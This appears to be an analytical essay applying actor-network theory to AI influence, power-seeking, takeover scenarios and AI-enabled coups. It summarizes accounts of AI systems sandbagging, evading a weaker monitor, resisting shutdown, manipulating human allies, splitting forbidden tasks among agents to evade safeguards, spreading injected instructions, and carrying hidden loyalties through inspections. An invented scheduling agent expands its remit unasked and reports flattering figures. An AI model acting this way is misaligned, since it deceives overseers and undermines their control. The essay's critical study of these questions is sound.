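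Latour thinks that a prince who relies only on human allies is at a disadvantage against one who also uses things as allies. A rival can try to win over any of a prince's human supporters, but he can't bribe a wall or frighten a pulley. A prince who replaces some of his supporters with things can therefore spend less time keeping people loyal. He can also use things to keep his remaining supporters where he wants them. The cases below come from Latour's other writings and from older histories, not from the essay.

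The ancient biographer Plutarch writes that the mathematician Archimedes told King Hiero of Syracuse that a small force could move any weight. When the king asked for proof, Archimedes sat at some distance from a loaded ship that many men had struggled to haul ashore and drew it toward him with a set of pulleys. Hiero was impressed and had him build war engines for the city. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour uses the story to define both power and the lever as the least that one needs to hold, and use cleverly, to get the greatest effect. He says he doesn't know whether he means the machine or the king, and that it doesn't matter.

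Latour returned to the story in *We Have Never Been Modern*, under the title "Archimedes' coup d'état". In his account, a king had until then spoken for the crowd without being stronger than it, so he lost if all his subjects turned on him. With the pulleys, one man could outpull a multitude, which gave the king a source of strength that did not depend on his subjects' consent. This goes further than Hobbes's story, in which the Leviathan is only as strong as the people who let him speak for them. Some writers worry about rulers who could use AI in place of human helpers because those rulers would also have strength that did not depend on consent.

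The end of Plutarch's story is less encouraging for princes. Archimedes' machines had greatly reduced the number of people on whom Syracuse's safety depended, but the city still needed alert guards. When the Romans besieged it after Hiero's death, the machines drove back their ships and soldiers so effectively that the Roman general gave up on storming the walls. Then he noticed a carelessly guarded tower. He waited for a festival, when the Syracusans had been drinking, and sent men over the wall at night.

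Machiavelli had considered non-human allies, and he devoted much of one chapter to fortresses. He mentions the Countess of Forlì, who was saved by a fortress when conspirators murdered her husband and the townspeople rose, because she could hold out there until help came from Milan. The fortress did her little good some years later, when Cesare Borgia attacked and her subjects sided with him. Machiavelli concluded that the best fortress is not to be hated by the people. He therefore counted some things among a prince's resources, but judged that their value depends on the people around them. The argument in *The Prince for Machines* is most persuasive as an addition to his advice. A prince who recruits things still needs people, but he changes which people he needs and how many.

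### A porter, a spring and a speed bump

Ordinary people use the same method whenever they are tired of asking others to behave. In ANT, "delegation" means handing a task or a rule to a person or thing that will carry it out in one's absence. Latour's example is a door at La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris where a group of historians of science had their center. On a freezing February day, he found a handwritten notice on the door about its automatic closer, or "groom": "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed".

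Latour suggests finding out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone who wanted to enter a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again behind them, instead of gently pushing a door. The carpenter who hung the door delegated the rest of the work to the hinges.

But visitors leave doors open. The historians can't train everybody who might come in, but they could hire a porter and train only him. This is the prince's problem on a small scale. The porter has a boring and badly paid job, and if he falls asleep the whole arrangement fails. He may be reliable for two months and let everyone down on the sixty-second day. Supervising him takes as much effort on that day as on the first, whereas most of the work on a thing such as a hinge comes at the start, and after that it needs only occasional oil.

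So the historians install a spring. It reliably closes the door, but slams it so hard that a visitor who follows too closely gets a bloody nose. People who work in the building learn to keep their distance, but strangers don't know they have to. Latour uses the sociologist Madeleine Akrich's word "prescription" for the behavior a device requires of its users. A better closer has a hydraulic piston, which takes energy from each visitor's push and uses it to shut the door slowly. Small children and frail old people may be unable to push hard enough to get in, though nobody at the center decided to keep them out.

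The speed bump in *Pandora's Hope* shows that delegation can alter a rule while keeping its effect. A university wants drivers to slow down on campus so that they don't hit students. A sign or a guard would work only on drivers who cared about students or feared the guard. A concrete bump works on nearly everyone, because drivers slow down to protect their cars, whether or not they care about the students. It keeps slowing cars even after the people who decided on it have left, and at night when there are no students to protect. It also slows ambulances, which a guard would have waved through.

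Delegating a task to a thing therefore gives up some judgment in exchange for constancy. Latour was not writing about AI systems, but the trade looks different with them. A program that can read a situation might let the ambulance pass. It would also be less constant than the concrete, so its user, like the porter's employer, would have to wonder what it would do on the sixty-second day.

### A goal that neither had

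The speed bump changes what the driver has to do to get what he wants, but his wishes stay much the same. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, the chapter of *Pandora's Hope* on technology, Latour argues that a thing can also change what a person wants. He begins with two slogans from the American gun control debate. Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people and that guns do nothing by themselves.

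Each slogan attributes the killing to only one party. In the first, the gun turns a good citizen into a killer, while in the second, the killer was going to kill anyway and the gun only made it quicker. Latour grants that nobody quite believes either version, and he proposes to look at what happens when the person and the gun come together. An angry man wants to hurt someone but isn't strong enough, so he picks up a gun. He may use it to do what he already intended, or the gun's function may take over. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which a new goal appears. The man only wanted to injure, but now that he is holding a gun he wants to kill.

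The gun has changed as well, from an object in a drawer into a weapon pointed at someone. Latour therefore assigns the act to the combination, which he calls a citizen-gun or a gun-citizen. He sees action in general as belonging to an association rather than to any one member of it. B-52 bombers do not fly, he writes; the U.S. Air Force flies, with its planes, runways, mechanics and fuel.

The point about flying is hard to dispute. The point about the gun is partly a claim about psychology, and Latour supports it with a vignette and no data. Someone would have to study angry people with and without guns to learn how often a weapon creates an intention and how often it only makes an existing one easier to carry out. Latour also concludes that the actants must share responsibility for what happens. This follows if "responsibility" means having contributed to the result, but not if it means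 blame, since a court can reasonably punish the man and merely confiscate the gun.

Even so, the example shows that an actor's goals can change as it gains allies. Hiero first asked Archimedes for a demonstration with a ship, and asked for war engines only after he had seen it. The prince, by contrast, seems to know what he wants before he looks for allies, and to want the same thing afterward.

### Politics with the things included

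If rulers, companies and individuals all govern people partly through objects, an account of politics that includes only people will miss much of how they do it. Latour says that *The Prince for Machines* is about a politics for controlling technology, and that it ends by redefining politics as the well-being of assemblies of humans and non-humans. He reaches this definition by denying that anyone can cleanly separate a technology's content from its social context.

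Tom West made the same discovery by examining a rival's computer. As Latour retells it from Tracy Kidder's book about the Eagle project, a friend let West into a building at night, where he pulled the circuit boards out of a VAX, a machine he had feared for a year. He was relieved to see that it was complex and expensive. He also thought he saw DEC's organization chart in it. Too much protocol governed how its parts communicated, he felt, and he took this for the caution of a large and successful bureaucracy. When someone asked whether that was true, he said it didn't matter, because the theory was useful. An engineer deciding what to build next had to consider the rival company along with its wiring.

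His answer is also a warning that a useful theory about a competitor may be false. One man's impressions are weak evidence that content and context are inseparable. DEC's engineers might have had purely electrical reasons for the protocol, and an analyst would need their design records to find out.

The car in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* better illustrates what politics with things involves. Latour owned a car that flashed a light and sounded a piercing alarm until he fastened his seat belt. One morning, in a bad mood, he held out for twenty seconds and then gave in. He then imagines that engineers connect the belt to the ignition so that the car won't start without it, and that he has his mechanic disconnect the sensor. The engineers respond with a belt that straps the driver in automatically when he shuts the door, so he can escape it only by driving with the door open. Latour calls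 the rule built into the car a program of action: if the car is moving, the driver is wearing a belt. The law already contained this rule, but the struggle over whether he would obey it took place between a driver, a mechanic and some engineers. Voters had no say over the alarm, though they could argue about the statute.

In *Prince of Networks* (2009), the philosopher Graham Harman summarizes Latour's position: "All reality is political, but not all politics is human." It is hard to say what a politics this broad is for. We have a fairly clear idea of a driver's well-being, but it is unclear what a seat belt's well-being could mean beyond the belt working. Somebody would also have to speak for the things, usually the engineers who made them. Those engineers would then be witnesses to what their own designs require, much as the St Brieuc biologists were the main witnesses to what scallops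 do.

The definition is more helpful about timing. While West was still choosing chips, his engineers, his boss and the marketing department could all try to change Eagle, and they did. Five years later in Paris, Whittaker could only accept it as it was or reject it. A legislature can repeal a law in a day, but a city has to send out a road crew to remove speed bumps, and a company has to rewrite its software to change computers. People who want a say in what a technology makes them do therefore have to ask for it while the designers are still arguing. If we extend this point beyond Latour's cases to AI systems, people have to ask before engineers connect a system to the accounts and equipment it will operate, and before other people's work depends on it.

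## The view that an AI system can be the one who enrolls

In Callon's account of St Brieuc, three biologists make the first move, and he thought their reasons mattered little. He described them by their effects on the larvae, the fishermen and their own colleagues. If enrolling others requires only such effects, it doesn't require a mind, and a program that had them would also be enrolling people. The case for using ANT as a model of AI influence starts from this premise.

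In the founders' best-known cases, people and organizations do the enrolling. EDF, the biologists, Tom West and King Hiero started the projects, and the batteries, larvae, chips and pulleys could only accept or refuse the roles they were given. A speed bump likewise holds drivers to a rule that a university chose. Neither a scallop nor a speed bump could have written the biologists' reports, which told a fishing community what its long-term interests were.

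A language model can write such a report. It can describe a company's problem to managers so that the model's own output appears to be the solution. It can then write to the people whose help the plan needs, change the plan when they object, and summarize their answers for a board. People may ignore all of it, as the fishermen could have ignored the biologists. But non-human actants can now propose roles as well as fill them, though this extends the theory by inference.

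### How little it takes to be an actor

Some recent writing on AI reaches the same premise in other ways. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) defines a social actor as any entity whose behavior influences the behavior of others within a social system, an old sociological definition that it traces to Talcott Parsons. By this definition, widely used language models are social actors, because what they write changes what people do. The paper denies that this makes them conscious or morally responsible. It also cites Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's 1996 finding that people respond socially to computers even when they know the computers are not human.

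The definition is too broad to identify an enroller, since it would include a dog whose barking influences the behavior of a whole street. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a narrower test as part of an argument that some AI systems are a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. Under this test, an entity functions as an actor when others must arrange their behavior around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. The paper compares AI systems to corporations. People were already bargaining with corporations and suing them before the law recognized them, and that recognition did not depend on showing that a corporation had a soul. Markets fail the test because nobody can trace a particular decision to "the market" the way a customer can trace a frozen bank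 account to a fraud detector.

However, that customer also has to deal with the bank, and the test doesn't show whether the program or its owner is the actor. Being hard to avoid also isn't the same as enrolling. A navigation app gathers positions from drivers' phones, presents them as "traffic" and sends other drivers down side streets. It represents many people and redirects many more, but it doesn't change their aims, since they already wanted to get home when they opened it. An enroller in Callon's sense would also change what they thought they needed.

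### Power-seeking without a goal

In AI risk arguments, "power-seeking" normally means that a system aims to gain power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes the worry as being about artificial agents that aim to acquire power and disempower humanity in the process. He thinks the argument needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defenses establishes one.

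*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, uses the term "power-seeking" without implying an aim. Its account is "new materialist", meaning that it treats physical things as helping to produce social life. It starts from Latour's list of what objects can do to human action, such as authorize, allow, afford and encourage it, and proposes that non-human actors can also seek.

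"Seek" is a stronger verb than the others because it implies a direction that persists over time, whereas we can check that a door allows a wheelchair through by looking at the door and the wheelchair. ANT calls a direction that needs no mind behind it a "program of action", meaning what an actant tends to do or to make others do. Latour's car, with its seat-belt alarm, had one, though nobody thinks the car wanted to protect him. On this reading, a system seeks power if it tends to draw more people, data and machines into arrangements in which they act for it, regardless of what happens inside it.

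Chatbots fit this idea well. Suppose a chatbot defers to its users, praising their plans and giving way when they disagree. Some users enjoy this and come back more often. Their conversations supply data for training the next version, and their subscriptions help pay for more computing power, which lets the company serve more users. If the company then trains the next version on what users liked, the deference will probably survive. Someone could describe this cycle without attributing a wish to the chatbot, by asking what the deference makes users do, who supplies the data and computing power, and what each party would lose by stopping. How strongly chatbots hold people would have to be measured.

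The article rejects the story that AI systems will take over and disempower us. It aims to separate power-seeking from "apocalyptic discourses about AI's future risks to humanity", which its title contrasts with a "banal reality". But its redefinition of power-seeking does not depend on its view of the future. Someone who fears a takeover could accept that power-seeking is already ordinary and still worry about where it leads. They would then have to show how keeping a lonely user in conversation for another hour develops into control that humans can't take back.

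### When machines recruit machines

An AI system could recruit other AI agents as well as people. Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses ANT as a framework for studying AI agents that interact with one another. Criminologists have mostly treated AI as a tool, either for their own research or for criminals, and Campedelli wants them to treat agents as participants in society. Other criminologists had already applied the theory to botnets, the networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely.

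Campedelli applies translation to groups of AI agents that work together. One agent's output becomes another's input, and he thinks the group can drift into behavior that no human intended. He says agents have "social" agency, meaning they can produce tangible effects and alter relationships, and that this requires no consciousness or intent. He sides with philosophers who treat agency as a matter of degree and judge it by interactivity, autonomy and adaptability rather than beliefs and desires.

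Some of the cases he collects from other people's reviews fit the vocabulary better than others. In Germany's gasoline market, pricing algorithms independently learned to sustain collusive prices. They coordinated without an enroller, since no algorithm defined the others' problem, made itself indispensable or spoke for the rest. An experiment with specialized agents is closer to Callon's account because the agents had roles that fitted together. They got around safety restrictions by handing parts of a forbidden task to one another, and together produced software exploits that no single agent could have produced.

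Another experiment bears on Latour's claim that people pass on an order only when they have a reason to. Malicious instructions spread through a network of language models like a computer worm, overriding safeguards. The models apparently needed only to read the instructions to pass them on, whereas the hospital director and the nurse who handled a minister's order had to see some advantage in doing so. If that holds outside the laboratory, an AI system could recruit other machines with far less bargaining than people require, though whoever wrote a better instruction could presumably take them away just as easily.

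Campedelli uses ANT only briefly and doesn't analyze any of these cases using Callon's four moments. The real-world cases also predate generative AI. His paper gives good grounds for describing machines as parties to translation, but leaves open whether a machine can direct it.

### Takeover stories as recruitment

Two well-known takeover scenarios describe the process at greater length. Neither uses ANT, so reading them as sequences of enrollment is this report's interpretation.

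Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, is useful here because it sets motive aside. Karnofsky supposes that people keep building AI systems that, for some weird reason, coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether the systems could succeed with no more than human ability. Training the first human-level system might take 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations, and running a copy might take 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or roughly 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce equal to perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

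These copies would run on servers that people can unplug, so they would need a place safe from shutdown. In Karnofsky's story, they get one through human allies, whom they win over by manipulation, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The AIs give the allies inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. This closely matches Callon's triangle, in which one party puts something between an ally and its other ties. Here, a person's name on a lease stands between the servers and the authorities, who would find it hard to detect a threat on what is officially human property. Most of the other recruits don't need to be deceived. Companies install AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, so the systems grow by the easiest of Latour's methods, offering people what they already want.

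Karnofsky holds that the outcome ultimately depends on the number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans. The St Brieuc study suggests treating such totals more carefully. The human allies are bound by threats and promises, and the fishermen kept their promises only until there was something to catch. The copies also have to stay loyal to one another. Karnofsky assumes that they coordinate and suggests in a note that they could open email accounts and write to each other, but the fishermen and their delegates could communicate too. Copies of one program may well agree more easily than fishermen do, but ANT would count them as one actor only after somebody had shown what holds them together.

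In AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, the recruitment happens mostly in the open. By September 2027 the American company OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and about fifty times as fast. Together they make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week. The White House needs OpenBrain to stay ahead of China, and OpenBrain needs Agent-4 to do so. Agent-4 thus occupies an obligatory passage point that it did not have to create. Officials have a contingency plan to seize other companies' data centers for OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

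The company's researchers can barely follow Agent-4's work, so they rely on an older system, Agent-3, to check it. They know Agent-4 through Agent-3, much as the audience in Brest knew the scallops through the biologists' curves. Agent-3's reports are unreliable because it cannot understand Agent-4's internal reasoning language. Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data center. As long as it looks trustworthy, people give it more responsibility, including the job of designing its successor. The government and the company have agreed on an emergency shutdown system, which would be their means of dissidence, but using it would slow them down in a race they are determined to win.

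Enrollment explains fairly well how Agent-4 comes to be so widely trusted, but not why it deliberately underperforms on research that might expose it. The scenario explains that by giving Agent-4 aims, including growing in influence and avoiding shutdown. It is also debatable who enrolls whom, since officials and executives have defined the problem before Agent-4 exists. Both scenarios are stories, so they show that a takeover can be described as recruitment without obvious gaps, but not that one would happen that way.

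### An illustration: twelve departments and one roster

A smaller case makes it easier to see what the AI system contributes. The following one is invented, including its numbers.

A hospital group has twelve departments with 75 nurses each. Each department has a coordinator who spends ten hours a week on the roster, which she keeps in her own spreadsheet. When a shift is unfilled, she phones nurses, and if none can come, she hires a temporary nurse for $600. The group buys an AI scheduling agent, a language model that can read calendars and send messages, and instructs it to reduce the number of unfilled shifts.

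The agent starts by comparing the twelve spreadsheets, though nobody has asked it to. It reports that the group hired temporary nurses for 300 shifts last month, and that for 120 of those shifts a qualified nurse in another department was free and wanted extra hours. This is problematization: according to the report, the finance director is wasting $72,000 a month, the coordinators are phoning the wrong people, and the nurses are missing paid work they would like, but all of them can get what they want if the departments share their calendars and let the agent match nurses to gaps.

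Four departments agree to try it. The agent now texts nurses as soon as a gap opens and gives the shift to the first who accepts. Since the texts arrive hours before the coordinator would have called, nurses stop waiting for her calls, and she stops ringing the temporary staffing firm. This is interessement, because the messages have come between people who used to deal with each other directly. Four departments make six pairs that can lend each other staff, and nine make 36, so every department that joins gives the others another reason to stay.

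The agent has to bargain with departments to enroll them. The emergency department joins only when the agent adopts a rule that nobody without emergency training may fill gaps in its roster, and surgery insists on keeping its operating teams together. After a year, nine departments have joined. Their coordinators have moved to other work, which saves 90 hours a week, and no one updates the nine old spreadsheets. Intensive care, maternity and psychiatry have kept their own rosters.

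Each month the agent sends the board a chart showing that nurses accepted 94 percent of the shifts it offered them, and concludes that staff are happy with flexible rosters. This is mobilization, in which a tap on a phone counts as a vote for the system, just as an anchored larva counted as a vote for the biologists' claim. Some of the 675 nurses may have accepted only because they believed that people who decline get fewer offers, but none of them is in the boardroom to say so. The same report recommends that the agent also approve requests for leave, since leave causes most of the remaining gaps, and the board agrees.

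The three departments that stayed out can still ignore the agent at no extra cost, but refusing it is now harder for everyone else. A nurse can turn down a shift, but she has no other roster to work from. A department that wants to stop using the agent has to find a coordinator and reconstruct 75 people's qualifications, leave and private arrangements. In the first month, this would have taken an afternoon. If it now takes five weeks, with 20 extra temporary shifts a week in the meantime, it costs $60,000. If the board cancels the contract, all nine departments that use the agent need new rosters at once. At the same rate that comes to $540,000, and probably more in practice, because the staffing firm may not be able to fill 180 extra shifts every week.

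Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a similar kind of lock-in. Organizations redesign their procedures around an AI system's outputs, staff become expert at working with it, and the system then shapes its own successors because adapting it is easier than starting again. By their test, the agent is an actor for nine departments but not for the other three, which can bypass it. This difference is reasonable if being an actor is a relation between a machine and the people around it, rather than a property of the machine.

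The board might never notice any of this while the texts keep arriving. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) draws on Callon's account of translation and proposes experiments that withdraw AI systems after people have grown used to them, to reveal their dependence. The hospital group could switch the agent off for a weekend and see which wards had a roster on Monday. It could also pay someone in each of the nine departments to keep a backup roster. At two hours a week each, that would use 18 of the 90 hours saved and make it much easier to stop using the agent.

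### Is "seeking" only another word for dependence?

A skeptic can accept every step of the hospital case and still object to the word "seeking." The departments have come to depend on software just as they depend on electricity, and nobody thinks the power grid is seeking anything. Calling the dependence "power-seeking" makes it sound as alarming as the risk arguments do, without showing that those arguments apply. This objection has some support from Latour, who complained that people who explain obedience by "power" have only renamed the obedience. Explaining the nine departments' dependence by the agent's "seeking" seems to do the same.

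One reply is that the word "enrollment" is useful if it helps us predict something that "dependence" does not. Suppose surgery withdraws its calendar. If the agent behaves like the grid, it will stop scheduling surgery and nothing else will change. But it might instead start texting surgical nurses individually, or send the board a report on the problems caused by surgery's absence. If we blocked those routes and it kept finding others that brought surgery back into the scheme, we would have learned about a tendency that we could not have inferred from how hard it is to leave. We could establish this by watching what the agent does, without a theory of its mind.

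This is a good answer, but anyone who gives it concedes a lot. Many people would say a system has a goal, at least in a thin sense that requires no feelings, if it keeps reaching the same result by new routes when others block the old ones. A defender who wants to avoid attributing any goals can only make the weaker claim that the system's ordinary operation draws people in and makes it harder to leave. That claim is true of the invented agent even if it would shut down without protest. It gives the hospital group a reason to keep backup rosters, but the board can't tell from it whether the agent would try to get around them.

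## The view that companies and rulers do the enrolling

Latour wrote that the U.S. Air Force flies, not B-52 bombers. He did not apply this reasoning to AI, but it implies that a company, rather than a chatbot alone, answers users' questions, using a model, data centers, power contracts and people who rated thousands of sample answers. Anyone who says that "the AI" has gained influence puts all of this into a black box, treating it as a single thing. An analyst who follows Latour should open the box and examine what it contains, including many people with plans of their own.

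On this view, an AI system is more like the nets at St Brieuc than the biologists who hung them. It is an ally that a company has recruited, or a device of interessement that the company places between its customers and their other ways of getting something done. Unlike a net, a language model can write a report telling managers what their problem is. A press officer also writes sentences that his minister never thought of, but newspapers still report them as the ministry's position. The ministry chose him, told him what to promote and can dismiss him, much as a company trains a model, instructs it and decides whether to keep selling it.

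### Agency as something people grant

*Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on sociology and linguistic anthropology and treats agency as a status that people attribute to one another and sometimes to things. It rejects the idea, common in the AI industry, that agency is a property each new model has more of. If this is right, examining a model on its own cannot establish how much agency it has, because that depends on what people attribute to it.

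They take their account of this status from N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is a person's ability to determine their own behavior, design it to achieve something and foresee how others will react. Accountability depends on other people, who may praise or blame the person, recognize their right to act or insist on their duty. A trainee surgeon may have as steady a hand as her supervisor, but the supervisor decides whether to operate and has to face the family if the patient dies.

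Timaite and Castelle use this scheme to compare six definitions of an agent that AI and robotics researchers published in the mid-1990s. All six give the agent control over its behavior and some ability to design it. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any accountability, because he thought others might expect an agent they had helped to return the favor. The definitions were picked as typical examples, so they don't show how common the omission was. But the two researchers find similar thinking in a 2023 OpenAI paper, which treats "agenticness" as a potentially helpful property of a system.

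Leaving out accountability can benefit whoever sells the agent. Suppose an airline's AI agent wrongly cancels a family's tickets. If people accept that the agent made the decision, the airline and the developer can deny responsibility. Timaite and Castelle use the term "agency washing" for how companies could avoid liability if the law recognized their agents as persons. They think the law is unlikely to do so soon, and they don't document a company that has escaped blame this way. But they also cite research finding that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable.

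Companies may find it easier to keep the credit. Markelj and Celis Bueno (2025) observe in *Vectoral Agents* that legal and economic institutions still credit people with outcomes that people and machines produce together. These institutions reward human effort with wages and profit, for instance, even when an algorithm did much of the work. If both observations hold, a company could credit its founders for its agent's successes and blame the agent for its failures.

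As a remedy, Timaite and Castelle support "social licensing", an idea from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues. Regulators would decide which machines may act as agents, in which settings, and who is responsible for them. California has already done something similar with self-driving cars. It has permitted them within limits and with insurance, and it has also withdrawn permission. In Callon's terms, which Timaite and Castelle don't use here, licensing makes the state an obligatory passage point for the company, because the company can't put its cars on the road without a license.

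The paper supports the company view but criticizes actor-network theory (ANT). ANT counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, and Timaite and Castelle think it fails to address power and accountability. They cite the sociologist Monica Casper's warning that attributing agency to non-humans may deflect attention from the people responsible. Latour's claim that a gun and the man holding it share responsibility is open to this criticism. An analyst could avoid the problem by using ANT to trace everyone who designed, sold and approved a system, then asking separately who should answer for it, because ANT has no rule for assigning blame.

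Timaite and Castelle's argument also applies better to questions of blame than to questions of danger. If a program deletes a hospital's records, the records are gone whether or not anyone considers the program an agent. Timaite and Castelle call it nonsensical to say that the agency of AI systems is increasing. But flexibility, as they define it, could increase without any change in accountability, and people who fear advanced AI could restate their worry in those terms.

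### Who gets to use their judgment

Lee's *Reassembling Agency* (2025) stays closer to actor-network theory and studies how scientists decide what to leave to machines. He turns "agency" into a verb, "agencing", which means arranging and arguing over what people and machines each get to decide. He has interviewed and observed people in bioscience laboratories on and off since 2011, and he distinguishes three ideal types, which are deliberately simplified patterns that a single laboratory may combine.

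In concentrated agencing, scientists rely on close acquaintance with a few specimens. A team studying how limbs regrow may photograph the same few animals every day for weeks, and such scientists worry that an algorithm will spoil data they know well. In panoramic agencing, a laboratory has too many samples for anyone to know individually, so it uses algorithms to remove noise and make the samples comparable. Emergent agencing is typical of machine learning. Scientists let a model find patterns they could not have found themselves, and use their own judgment mainly to prepare its training data and choose how to measure its success.

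Lee points out that a laboratory that imports an algorithm or a trained model also imports choices that people made elsewhere, perhaps in a technology company. The same should be true of an office that buys an AI system, though he does not discuss offices. If the vendor has already decided what counts as a good answer, the office staff can correct particular answers but will find it harder to change the standard. An observer who watched only the staff and their screens would miss the people who set that standard.

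A scene that Lee put together from several interviews and conversations fits the company view less well. In it, a computer scientist who has worked on AI for thirty years describes a model for detecting depression in mothers' faces. The model told expressions apart, but it also grouped the data by the faces themselves, a pattern he had not told it to look for. People were still in charge in one sense, because they had chosen the data and could have chosen differently, but apparently nobody had decided on this result. An analyst who traces a system's behavior back to its makers may find only that someone chose the data or a measure of success without knowing what would follow.

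### Warnings that make the laboratories necessary

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who also has an AI company, have both signed public warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. Such a warning from someone selling the product can be read as a problematization, in which the speaker gives everybody a goal and an obstacle. Governments want to keep the public safe but don't understand the most advanced systems. The public wants new medicines and cheaper services but could lose everything if a system got out of control. Both then need people with inside knowledge of these systems, many of whom work at the companies building them. Controlling advanced AI becomes an obligatory passage point, as the anchorage of larvae was at St Brieuc.

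In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) supply much of the material for this reading, though they don't use Callon's terms. They argue that powerful companies promote the story of human-level AI to raise their own value. They add that a company that warns of uncontrollable AI while building it is certain to get attention from politicians, journalists and the public. Politicians have taken up the warnings. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organization, gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament.

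Bareis and colleagues spend most of the paper reviewing 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI. Almost none of the articles discussed the chips, investment, server farms or political conditions on which an uncontrollable system would depend. They mostly presented AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities keep growing. This is good evidence that academic risk arguments leave out the network behind a system. The criticism applies less well to takeover stories outside the journals, since Karnofsky's AIs need people to rent servers for them and AI 2027 tracks who controls the world's computing power. A review of academic articles also can't show that companies profit from the warnings. Showing that would require comparing what companies said with what happened to their funding, their customers and the rules they had to follow.

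Even if companies do profit, Callon's rule of agnosticism doesn't support dismissing the warnings. A problematization can be accurate even when it benefits the people who make it. The St Brieuc biologists made themselves indispensable by saying that the scallop fishery was in danger, and catches were in fact falling. Callon also thought people's interests were as open to dispute as their beliefs, but a critic who dismisses the warnings as marketing has to be more certain about what executives want than about what the machines might do. Agnosticism equally forbids the observer to vouch for the people who give the warnings.

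Bareis and colleagues are not bound by Callon's rule, and they have other reasons for doubt. They object, for example, to articles that calculate the probability of a catastrophe with false precision, or that assume consciousness will emerge from more computing. Whether those objections are right does not depend on who profits from the warnings.

Many of those giving the warnings have no laboratory to promote. Computer scientists and engineers wrote most of the articles in the review. Bareis and colleagues name Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honored researchers in the field, among those who make the strongest claims. Academics may still gain citations or influence, and the paper raises the possibility that journals reward sensational claims. But some of the proposals that came with the warnings would have hurt laboratories. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American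 nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. The Center for AI Safety helped to write a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it. These proposals would have made governments and independent safety researchers more necessary, while companies would have had to wait or submit to tests. An analyst should therefore ask whom each warning would make indispensable.

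### A prince who needs fewer people

A ruler, or someone who wants to become one, could also do the enrolling. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. They note that rulers have needed many people to cooperate with them. A general seizing a capital needs officers to pass on his orders, soldiers to carry them out and civil servants to keep the city running. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. The report's central argument is that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, so that a very small group could take power without winning over anyone else.

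The report describes several ways of doing this. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems trained to obey him personally. The head of an AI company might secretly build loyalty to himself into the systems he supplies to an army. They would pass the army's inspections and later act for him. A few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons for it.

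Latour's prince likewise gains an advantage by replacing unreliable people with things, but his things can do much less. Archimedes' pulleys gave King Hiero the strength of a crowd, yet they couldn't question a suspect or run a ministry. If AI systems could do such jobs, a ruler could replace the people in the middle of a chain of command as well as those who supply the muscle at the end. In Latour's translation model, a ruler can't count on his orders because each of the people in the middle may drop or alter them. If perfectly loyal machines took their place, an order would arrive just as the ruler gave it, much as in the diffusion model that Latour rejected.

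Latour's account also suggests counting the people the ruler would still need to run the power stations, replace failed chips and guard the data centers. At Syracuse, one carelessly guarded tower was enough to let the Romans in. Unless machines could do those jobs too, a coup leader would exchange an army for a much smaller group of technicians. They might be easier to pay and watch, but each could do him far more damage by walking out. Unlike with a wall, a rival might also win over an AI system by stealing it, retraining it or slipping it new instructions.

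The ruler also has to worry that the AI systems will take power for themselves, much as Machiavelli worried about capable mercenary captains. A commenter on the forum post about *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI systems to carry it out, because most people oppose the coup and he can't easily use them to control the systems. The commenter concludes that this would make it very easy for misaligned systems, whose aims differ from the ones people intended, to seize power.

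If this is right, a danger from rulers can turn into a danger from machines. A coup leader who replaces people with AI systems does the enrolling at first, but he also removes the people who could have stopped the systems later. How much this matters depends on whether the systems have aims of their own, which neither he nor an observer can learn by counting his allies.

### Telling the two readings apart

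We can retell the hospital example with the vendor as the enroller. The vendor's staff decided that unfilled shifts were a problem their product could solve. They designed the agent to look for savings across departments, and they earn more whenever another department joins. In this version, the agent's texts to the nurses are the vendor's device of interessement, and the agent's report to the board is a sales pitch for the vendor.

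Both versions fit the monthly chart, the nine abandoned spreadsheets and the vendor's growing income, which would grow whoever had started the expansion. To help choose between them, the hospital group could change one party at a time, starting by keeping the vendor's instructions and replacing the underlying model with another company's. If the new model also proposed to take over requests for leave, the idea probably came from the instructions. If it kept to filling shifts, while the old model went on proposing expansions under several vendors' instructions, we would have reason to attribute the tendency to the old model. Two models trained in similar ways might share the tendency, though, so the group should also try both with no instructions beyond filling shifts.

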